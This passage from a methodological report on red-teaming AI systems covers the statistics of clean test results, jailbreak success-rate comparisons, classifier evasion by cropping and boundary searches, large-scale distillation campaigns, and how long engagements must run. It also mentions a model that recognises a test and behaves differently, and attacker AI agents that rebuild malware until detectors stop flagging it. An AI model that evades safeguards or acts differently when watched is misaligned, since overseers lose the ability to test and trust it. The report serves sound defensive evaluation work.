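Independence is harder to achieve than a count of prompts suggests, because testers often write many variations on a few ideas. If the model resists one variation, it will probably resist the others as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

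effective number of attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 300 prompts in 12 families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 88. The upper bound then rises from 1 per cent to a little over 3 per cent. This is only a first approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the families for the final report.

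Testers must also count successes and attempts in the same unit. In one example from Kaur's paper, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and reported harmful responses to four of them. The 95 per cent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the figure that matters to someone who receives a single response.

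### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. The shift is between two hypotheses, that the system has an elevated failure rate p₁ or an acceptable one p₀. After n clean attempts, the tester multiplies the earlier odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

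Suppose the elevated rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate is half that. Each clean attempt multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so a single attempt barely changes them. After 138 clean attempts, the odds have halved, and a tester who started with even odds would put the probability of elevated risk at 33 per cent. After 458, the odds are a tenth of what they were and the probability is 9 per cent.

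Rarer failures need much larger tests. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, halving the odds takes 1,386 clean attempts and cutting them to a tenth takes 4,602. Kaur assumes that a tester could reasonably make at most 100,000 attempts. Below a failure rate of about 0.0014 per cent, even that many clean attempts would not halve the odds, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

The value of a factor of two depends on the two rates being compared. In the first example, the "acceptable" system fails 0.5 per cent of the time, so an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.3 per cent chance of breaking it. Being confident that the rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent would therefore be of little use to the marketplace. The client should choose rates that lead to different outcomes against the attacker it expects. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker has a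 63 per cent chance of at least one success if the rate is 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance if it is 0.01 per cent. It takes about 2,560 clean attempts to cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value.

Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, an elevated harmful-response rate of 1 per cent and an acceptable rate of 0.5 per cent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful response. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable rate. The elevated rate would produce about five harmful responses and the acceptable rate between two and three, so a single one suggests the acceptable rate.

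A security tester usually cares about that single failure for a different reason. An attacker may be able to reuse the attack that caused it, in which case the average failure rate no longer matters much. Kaur treats this case separately. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that the system can fail, but a clean result gives almost no evidence about whether an untried method would work.

The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security vendor. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check. The assumptions are weaker, because the failure rates in the examples are assumed rather than measured and every result depends on attempts being approximately independent.

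### Fewer tests that separate good systems from bad

The ceiling depends on how well a test separates the two hypotheses as well as on its size. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of a test procedure finds a failure if the system is at elevated risk, and q₀ the chance if the system is acceptable. Even an acceptable system may fail occasionally, and the scoring may record a failure that did not happen. Each clean run multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

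(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90 per cent and q₀ is 10 per cent, one clean run divides the odds by nine. A fixed set of prompts with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent would need about 4,400 clean attempts to do the same. A high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative. If q₁ and q₀ are both 90 per cent, a clean run doesn't change the odds, because the procedure breaks nearly everything.

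Each attempt is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has made one attempt. For a second independent attempt, another tester has to start again without seeing the first one's notes. Counting the 100 prompts as separate attempts would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The number of successful attacks a test finds can depend heavily on its search procedure. The non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It was looking for "universal jailbreaks", which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert-guided ones qualified. On Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 and 385. Neither search found any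 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Expert attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 46 per cent of the time. If a new model were equally weak, the probability of five independent expert attacks all failing would be only 4.5 per cent. Random attacks succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time, so about 170 would have to fail to give equally strong evidence that the new model is not that weak. The expert attacks were probably not independent of one another, so five may be too few in practice, but a test using expert attacks would still need far fewer attempts.

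FAR.AI also usefully stated its clean results in terms of cost. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 on each of the two models where it found none. It described its standard as "a floor, not a ceiling" because all the techniques were already public.

Testers can estimate q₁ with a *positive control*, a system known to be vulnerable. The marketplace could give them a copy of its assistant with a known flaw, without telling them where it is. If independent testers find the flaw in nine out of ten runs, the estimate of q₁ is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. Running the same procedure on a copy that the marketplace considers acceptable gives an estimate of q₀. Neither estimate will apply exactly to the live assistant, especially if its weaknesses are of a different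 kind. Kaur warns that a model which recognises a test and behaves differently would make the estimate of q₁ too high.

### When two success rates can be compared

Clients often want to know whether a system has improved since the last test, or which of two systems is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates to answer such questions. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to (*measurement validity*).

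Their main example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same language model. The first had a success rate of 89 per cent and the second 31 per cent. The researchers sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings for the first method and kept the best of the 392, but took only one response for the second. Sampling alone could explain a gap of this size, since a request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

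Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone on a small version of Llama 2. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, without any jailbreak, and set the model to choose its words very randomly. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 per cent on this model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies judged success with different software, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a tester who claims that a method is effective should show that it works better than repetition alone.

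The 160 requests also have a validity problem. The original researchers wrote them to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A model that answers such requests will have a high "attack success rate" even if its answers violate no policy.

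Errors in scoring can distort a comparison even when the requests are sound. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a)).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first system, the scorer detects 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The scorer is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

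As with membership inference, most recorded successes will be false if real ones are rare. If an attack succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time and the scorer wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failures, about ten out of eleven recorded successes will be false. Repetition makes this worse, because at that error rate 100 failed attempts would still produce at least one recorded success 63 per cent of the time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts, has every apparent success judged again. This removes false successes but cannot recover real ones that the first scorer missed, so testers should also check a random sample of recorded failures.

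### What the report must state

For the marketplace's assistant, the testers might run 40 independent campaigns and record the results as follows.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant send a buyer's address to a seller |
| Budget | 40 campaigns of up to 100 attempts each |
| Access | Black-box, through ordinary seller accounts, with all safeguards on; model version recorded |
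| Scoring rule | A message containing the complete address counts as a success; a person checks every success and 200 random failures |
| Stopping rule | Each campaign ends at its first success or after 100 attempts |
| Repeats | The testers run each successful attack another 50 times in new sessions |
| Result and interval | 3 of 40 campaigns succeeded, or 7.5%; 95% interval from 1.6 to 20.4% |

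If a report omits the number of attempts, readers may mistake a rate over many attempts for a rate per attempt. In Gray Swan's public comparison of models, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports this correctly, but Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the percentage without mentioning the 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the rate per attack would be only about 0.16 per cent.

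The stopping rule also affects the estimate. If testers stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts, their estimates will average 4.7 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent, because an early success produces a very high figure. The testers in the example above avoid this problem by fixing the number of campaigns in advance and reporting the share that succeeded.

If all 40 campaigns had failed, the upper bound would be 7.2 per cent of campaigns. Treating the 4,000 attempts in those campaigns as independent would give a much lower bound of 0.07 per cent per attempt. But the testers adapted their attempts to earlier answers within each campaign, so the attempts were not independent. The report should therefore give the 7.2 per cent bound and say that it applies to campaigns of 100 attempts.

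## Do real attackers spend thousands of queries?

Some attackers do. In 2026, Anthropic and Google reported campaigns of 100,000 to 151 million queries by organisations trying to copy their language models. There is much less evidence of attackers using long searches to get a single file past a classifier. Most recorded attempts to get a file past one relied on simple tricks.

### Blurred logos and misspelt names

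*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers rarely use the methods researchers study. Attackers instead guess, follow rules of thumb, or exploit security gaps unrelated to the model. The research team includes staff from Meta and two security companies.

They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. This is weak evidence, because a report about a doctored photograph may use neither term, and an attack enters the database only if somebody notices and reports it.

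The researchers also looked at phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector built from several image classifiers had examined hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". An attacker can make all of these changes by hand, without querying the detector.

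Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain, since an educated guess and a computed alteration can look the same. Their analysts also received only pages that left the detector unsure. If an attacker's search had succeeded, the detector would probably have confidently labelled the resulting page harmless, and the analysts would never have seen it. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common among pages the detector was unsure about, but it can't show that optimised pages were rare.

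The attackers also had little feedback to guide a search. To learn the detector's verdict, they would have had to subscribe to the product, open their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. By contrast, the seller on the marketplace gets an answer after every upload.

Facebook's spam defences show another obstacle. They check whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, whether its activity looks normal, and only then whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check failed, and the same post can get different responses at different times. This would badly disrupt a boundary search. If the seller is halving an interval and a post is blocked because of the account rather than the content, the search continues in the wrong half.

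### When a sturdier model is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask whether a company should pay for a *robust* model, one that adversarial examples rarely fool. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if

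z < pA.

If accuracy is 95 per cent and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, it can lose less than a hundredth of a point.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary mistakes. If an error on an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives

z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 10 and p = 1 per cent, the permissible loss rises to 8.7 points. With r = 50 and one attack in 10,000 inputs, it is about half a point. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, which makes robust training harder still to justify.

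The algebra is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on p and r, and few companies have measured either. Both papers cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to work on robust models. That is evidence of the companies' priorities, but little evidence of how often anyone attacks them.

The conclusion also concerns only whether to buy one defence. Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper controls outside the model, which a client still has to test. For example, they suggest cryptographic signatures against poisoning. Signatures would reveal that somebody had altered a stored photograph, but they wouldn't stop the marketplace's seller, whose planted photographs arrive through the normal upload page.

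### The easier way in

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first printed in 2020), Bruce Schneier predicts that most attacks on machine learning systems will go through the ordinary software around the model. Researchers had built a plastic turtle that a classifier mistook for a gun, but an intruder inside the system could simply swap the labels "gun" and "turtle". Schneier draws an analogy with cryptography, where attackers seldom break a cipher because the software around it is much weaker. The essay has no incident data, but the analogy is a good reason to include the storage, accounts and training jobs around a model in any test.

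Schneier also concedes that querying a model is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, because it uses the system as intended. That advantage seems to have mattered a great deal to those trying to copy models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that stealing trade secrets used to require a break-in, whereas anyone with ordinary access to a commercial language model can now try to copy some of its abilities by asking it questions. Google saw frequent attempts in 2025 by companies and researchers around the world, but it saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

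### Copying on an industrial scale

Google describes one campaign in which attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google does not say how many accounts they used, and it says its systems recognised the attack in real time.

Anthropic has reported much larger campaigns. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The table also includes later accusations.

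| Accused company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | reported February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million |
| Alibaba, first count | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, later count | May to July 2026 | over 3,500 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 | over 23 million |

The first Alibaba count comes from *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), and the later one comes from *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Their periods overlap, so the two counts can't be added together. The Moonshot figures in the last row come from *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (The Free Press Journal).

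These campaigns are less conspicuous per account than their totals suggest. The 16 million exchanges come to about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could produce. At the peak of the later Alibaba campaign, nearly three million exchanges a day from 3,500 accounts would be roughly 860 a day per account. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

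All these numbers come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had yet responded publicly. Without the developers' logs, outsiders can't check who sent the queries or how many were used to train a model.

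US agencies have since made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and dates the campaigns back to at least late 2024. It describes software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies also have an interest in the rivalry with China, and may have relied partly on the developers' information. Even so, several developers report the same behaviour, and the number of queries attributed to the campaigns would have to be thousands of times too high for them to be the size of an ordinary test.

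The queries may also have been cheap. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese users pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for access to Claude. Resellers collect free sign-up credits, share subscriptions between customers, and sell logs of questions and answers to model developers. At a 90 per cent discount, a tester who works from official prices would underestimate the number of queries an attacker can afford by a factor of ten. Some copiers may pay for hardly any queries if they buy logs of other people's.

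These campaigns are weak evidence of whether anyone would run a long search against an image filter. Someone copying a language model can train on each answer, so they gain something from every query and can stop at any time. A boundary search may use 2,000 one-bit answers on a single photograph, and most of those answers are useless afterwards.

### Persistent attacks on detectors

Malware authors have a better reason to keep trying, since a file that gets past a detector can infect many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, that automated the process. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the file until the detection stopped, then prepared it for use against targets that included Ukrainian government bodies and drone manufacturers.

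This is a sustained trial-and-error attack on deployed defences. It isn't clear evidence of a search against a machine learning model, because Anthropic does not say whether the products used one or how many rounds the agents needed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found weaker signs of similar trial and error with malware called HONESTCUE. One account had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, which scans files with antivirus products, possibly to see which samples the products caught.

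Ordinary people can also be persistent. Raff and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Through many contributions, users taught it to post racist messages, which was a real poisoning attack that needed no algorithm.

Exact query counts are available from a 2021 contest, but it was a demonstration with the organisers' permission. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. Records obtained by Apruzzese and colleagues show that four teams succeeded against every detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged fewer than five queries for each of the 70 combinations of page and detector.

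The contest used query counts to rank the successful teams, which affected how they worked. The winning pair had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan after seeing that the leader had used only a few hundred. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead and finished on the last of the 42 days. They had deliberately waited to see other teams' results, so they did less than 42 days of work. The team with 9,982 queries seems to have automated its attack and probably put in much less effort. Outside a contest, an attacker who could easily make many queries would prefer the automated method.

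The sceptical case depends on skilled labour being expensive and simple tricks being good enough. AI agents that rewrite a file after every detection make that labour cheaper, and the recent attacks that need only 10 to 20 queries shorten the search. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote before either development, so their findings are a better guide to attackers' motives than to the current cost of an attack.

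### Ranking the attacks by profit

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that defenders compare what an attack would bring the attacker with what it would cost, including human effort. For the marketplace, this can be a rough sum:

profit = (successful listings × value of each) − (work + queries + accounts + expected cost of getting caught).

Suppose each prohibited listing earns the seller $40, their time is worth $20 an hour, a new account costs $5, and uploads are free. Cropping or re-photographing the item takes five minutes, and one attempt in four gets past the classifier. A successful listing then takes four attempts and 20 minutes on average, so it costs about $7 and leaves a profit of $33.

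The boundary search in the earlier example needs 2,200 uploads, which take one account 55 days or 55 accounts one day. The 55 accounts cost $275, and ten hours of setting up the software cost another $200. If the result is one listing, the seller loses $435.

The calculation changes if the search produces a pattern that the seller can lay over any photograph. If the pattern works 60 per cent of the time and takes a minute to apply, each listing costs about 56 cents instead of $6.67, and the search pays for itself after 78 listings. If the marketplace also learns to recognise cropped photographs, so that only one crop in 40 gets through, cropping costs $67 per listing and no longer makes money. The search then pays for itself after 13 listings.

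These estimates favour the pattern, because an alteration found on one photograph may not work on others, and moderators can more easily recognise a pattern that appears on dozens of listings. A newer attack could make the pattern more worthwhile. If 20 uploads were enough, one account could finish the search in a morning, and the seller would need only 33 listings to recover the $200 of work if crops still passed one time in four.

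The table compares four attacks under the marketplace's limits. It uses the figure of 800 planted photographs from the poisoning example and assumes that copying the classifier takes 10,000 uploads, a tenth of which are blocked.

| Attack | What the seller gains | Uploads | Blocks | Days for one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop or re-photograph | One listing | 4 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Plant photographs with a backdrop | Many listings, after the next training run | 3,333 | About 0 | 17, plus the wait |
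| Copy the classifier | Unlimited trials offline | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Search for a reusable pattern | Many listings, until somebody notices | 2,200 | 1,100 | 55 |

Planting photographs takes more uploads than the search but less than a third of the time, because the photographs show permitted goods, which the classifier is meant to allow. The seller doesn't know that 800 will be enough, so planting them is riskier than the table suggests. Model inversion would come last in this ranking because it earns the seller nothing.

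The testers should start with the easy edits. They could photograph 50 prohibited items and upload six versions of each, 300 in total: cropped, blurred, stretched, partly covered, against a different background, and taken from another angle. If the classifier blocks 90 per cent, the 270 blocks would use up one account's allowance for 14 days, so the testers need several accounts to finish quickly. They should also ask people whether a buyer could still recognise the item in the 30 photographs that passed.

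Thirty usable photographs would be a serious finding, and the marketplace should fix that weakness before it pays for a boundary search. The testers can then repeat the simple edits and recalculate the ranking, because slower attacks become more attractive once the easy one is blocked.

A company that sells a malware detector should use a different order and test automated rewriting of malware early, even if simple tricks also work. One file that gets past the detector may work against every customer, which can justify a very long search. An espionage service may also accept costs that a profit-seeking attacker would not, because it wants information.

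## How long must an engagement last, and what can shorten it?

An engagement has to last long enough to prepare the tests, finish the slowest attack, analyse the results and repeat the successful attacks after the client has made repairs. Testers can estimate this time from the attack and the target's limits, but in practice the number of days is often fixed first. The New Zealand testing firm Pulse Security explains in *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* that when a test would take too long, it either agrees to give some parts of the system less attention or sets a shorter time limit, which it calls timeboxing. The firm also complains that none of the five major testing standards it lists defines in a measurable way what to test first. If a client fixes the number of days without calculating how long each attack takes, the slow attacks may be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them.

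### Calculating the execution time

For a single attack,

execution time = max(Q / aR, F / aB) + W.

Q is the total number of queries, and F is the number flagged. R and B are the daily limits per account on total queries and flagged queries, and a is the number of accounts. W is the time spent waiting for training runs, which is zero unless the attack poisons the training data. The formula takes the larger of the two fractions because both limits apply at the same time.

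The marketplace limits each account to 200 uploads (R) and 20 blocks (B) a day. Suppose a boundary search takes 2,000 queries and the classifier blocks half of them. Under the upload limit alone, one account could finish in 10 days, but the block limit extends the search to 50 days. A tester who knew only about the upload limit would plan for 10 days and complete only a fifth of the search.

The table shows the formula's results for five attacks on the marketplace, with the live figures rounded up to whole days. The last column assumes a copy of the classifier that answers ten queries a second and has no limits.

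| Attack | Queries | Blocked | One account | Ten accounts | Copy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short boundary search | 20 | 10 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 seconds |
| Simple edits to 50 photographs | 300 | 270 | 14 days | 2 days | 30 seconds |
| Long boundary search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 days | 5 days | 200 seconds |
| Copying the classifier | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 days | 5 days | 17 minutes |
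| Stealthy search with no blocks | 50,000 | 0 | 250 days | 25 days | 83 minutes |

For poisoning attacks, W can be the largest term. In the earlier example with 800 planted photographs, uploading takes 17 days with one account or two days with ten, but in either case the next training run may be another month away. Testing on a replica of the training pipeline avoids that wait.

Testers should set Q to the number of queries at which they will give up, because an average can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model, the median attack took 103 queries and the mean was 1,555, but they allowed up to 40,000. If the marketplace's classifier behaved the same way and blocked half the queries, one account would need 3 days for the median, 39 for the mean and 1,000 for the full allowance.

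An engagement must also last longer if the testers want a success rate from 30 photographs instead of a single demonstration. The 30 long searches would total 60,000 queries and 30,000 blocks, which would take 150 days with ten accounts or 100 minutes on the copy. A live test of ordinary length can show that a long search is possible, but can rarely measure how often one succeeds.

The formula also assumes that answers arrive immediately. If the marketplace took five minutes to screen each upload, and the seller had to see each answer before choosing the next upload, 2,000 uploads would take about seven days, however many accounts the seller used. Most boundary searches avoid much of this delay because they can submit each round's random changes together. In the earlier example, each of the 20 rounds has 100 random changes and ten halving steps. The seller waits once for the random changes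 and once for each halving step, which makes 11 waits per round and 220 in all. At five minutes each, they take about 18 hours.

### From one attack to a whole engagement

Independent attacks can run in parallel if they have separate resources. Together, the first four attacks in the table produce 2,280 blocks. They take 12 days if they share ten accounts, but all finish within five days if each has its own ten. At the earlier price of $5 an account, the 30 extra accounts cost $150.

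Having different people work at the same time can also shorten an engagement. In an introduction to its AI red team, NVIDIA suggests that existing security testers could handle reconnaissance and conventional software flaws while machine learning researchers handle weaknesses in the model, but it prefers to put both groups on the same or adjacent teams because they learn from each other. Some attacks still have to wait for others. For example, testers who plan to develop altered photographs on a stolen copy of the classifier need to finish stealing it first.

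Retesting can take as long as the original attack. After the marketplace retrains its classifier, a photograph that used to pass may be blocked only because the decision boundary has moved slightly, and a new search might succeed just as quickly. The testers must therefore repeat the search as well as the upload that worked. With three days for set-up and three for analysis, and excluding the client's repair time, the long search takes the following number of days.

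| Where the search runs | Set-up | Attack | Analysis | Retest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One live account | 3 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 106 |
| Ten live accounts | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Copy of the classifier | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

On the copy, the attack takes 200 seconds, so people's work accounts for nearly all of the eight days.

A live test of this attack gains little from lasting more than a month, because the marketplace retrains its model every month. A 50-day search on one account would start against one model and end against another, and the boundary points from the first month might be useless in the second. The seller needs at least two accounts to finish a search before the model changes.

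### How long tests last in practice

The US cybersecurity agency CISA offers free assessments that include penetration tests of networks, web applications and wireless systems, along with a phishing campaign. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) allows one week for external testing, one week for internal testing and ten days for the final report. The two weeks of testing cover everything in the agreed scope, so a single slow attack would get only part of that time.

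Other bodies set no standard length. In *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, Britain's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) tells its teams to agree the dates with the testers based on the project's size. It asks for a test at least every 12 months and three months' notice of each one. That notice gives testers enough time to ask about rate limits, training dates and copies of the model before agreeing the end date.

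Financial regulators require much longer tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. These imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and are closer to what this field calls a red-team exercise. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active phase. The minimum is based on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests, and is meant to give testers time to carry out every stage of an attack and reach the agreed targets.

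The whole process takes far longer than the 12 weeks of testing. Before the test, gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes about four weeks. Afterwards, the testers have four weeks to report, and the firm's defenders have up to ten weeks to write their own report and replay the attack with the testers. Together these stages take about half a year, and the summary report and repair plan come after that.

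A single attack may also get much less than 12 weeks. Each test must include at least three scenarios, which the testers may run at the same time or one after another. Three scenarios run one after another over 12 weeks would average four weeks each. In exceptional circumstances, the testers may continue openly alongside the defenders, and the European Commission counts that time towards the minimum.

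The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers of the most advanced AI models comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most model evaluations, including time to design, debug, run and analyse them. These evaluations look for serious risks to society, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the figure is only a rough guide for a security test of an image filter.

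None of these documents bases its figure on the number of queries an attack needs. The table compares the engagement lengths they give with the time two of the marketplace attacks would take, assuming that attacks can run at weekends. It allows six of the code's 20 working days for set-up and analysis, which leaves 14 working days, or 20 calendar days, for the attack.

| Documented length | Days for the attack | Accounts for the long search | Accounts for the stealthy search |
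|---|---|---|---|
| CISA: external testing | 7 | 8 | 36 |
| European Commission: code of practice | 20 | 3 | 13 |
| European Commission: DORA, three scenarios in sequence | 28 | 2 | 9 |
| European Commission: DORA, scenarios in parallel | 84 | 1 | 3 |

The long search fits into CISA's single week of external testing if the testers have eight accounts, which would cost the seller $40. A shortage of accounts therefore limits this attack more than the length of the test does. The length of the test matters more for poisoning. If the next training run is a month away, only the 12-week test is certain to last until then, and even that test may end before the marketplace releases the new model.

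### Access before a model's release

Testers of new AI models often have to work between the end of training and release. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asked US developers to give the federal government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework for these tests is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. The time actually spent testing may therefore be far shorter than 30 days.

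An outside tester may get no time with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it had no early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026 (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). ITPro, citing Politico, also reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold their next models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

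Attackers can keep working for as long as the model is in use, so a short test before release cannot show what a patient attacker would achieve. If the test is too short for the slow attacks, the developer can release the model and set a date for finishing them, or give the testers a faster way to run them.

### Lifting the limits

The simplest way to shorten the long search is to exempt the testers' accounts from the marketplace's limits. At one upload a second, 2,000 uploads take 33 minutes instead of 50 days. The European Commission lists changing rate limits as one way to bring out what a model can do.

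The testers can then no longer claim that the search would succeed against the marketplace's normal defences. Exempting testers from monitoring has the same drawback. The UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* suggests marking the testers' internet addresses as trusted so that staff don't mistake the test for a real attack, unless the test is meant to measure how well the organisation reacts. MHCLG also reminds teams to remove the addresses from such lists afterwards, because a forgotten exemption weakens the defences.

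The marketplace can recover part of the lost claim by continuing to count blocks without acting on them. If the testers log 2,000 uploads and 1,000 blocks, they can report that one ordinary account would have needed 50 days. They can also check that the limits work as documented by using an ordinary account for two days, submitting 20 prohibited photographs on the first day and more than 200 permitted ones on the second. Neither step would show whether the marketplace would have linked ten accounts to one seller and closed them all.

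With the limits lifted, testers may also choose the wrong attack. Halving the interval at each step is fastest without limits, but a seller who faces the normal limits would do better with a search that triggers fewer blocks, so the testers should still use that search.

### Testing a copy of the system

Harguess and Ward write that testers usually run penetration tests of AI systems in a staging environment or on a replica, because an attack on the live system could corrupt the model or expose users' data. MHCLG asks for a separate test environment that behaves like the live service. A copy is also fast enough for the 30 searches that would have taken ten live accounts 150 days, and it stays the same throughout the test, whereas the live classifier changes every month.

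Results from a test copy apply to the live service only if the copy matches it. The copy may run last month's model, or it may skip the step that compresses each upload. It probably has no moderators, suspicious account histories or other customers, so it gives little evidence about whether the live service would detect the attack.

The testers can check whether the copy matches the live classifier by submitting the same 200 photographs to both, including many close to the decision boundary, where small differences are most likely to change the answer. If the live classifier blocks half of them, ten accounts can finish in half a day. If the two systems disagree on, say, 12 photographs, the testers should find out why before relying on any result from the copy, because an altered photograph that barely passes on one system may well fail on the other.

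### White-box access

Testers with white-box access don't need the queries that an outsider uses to estimate the gradient. The European Commission says that evaluators should get access to gradients and raw scores where appropriate, and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That version saves further time because testers can study what the model can do without first getting around its refusals.

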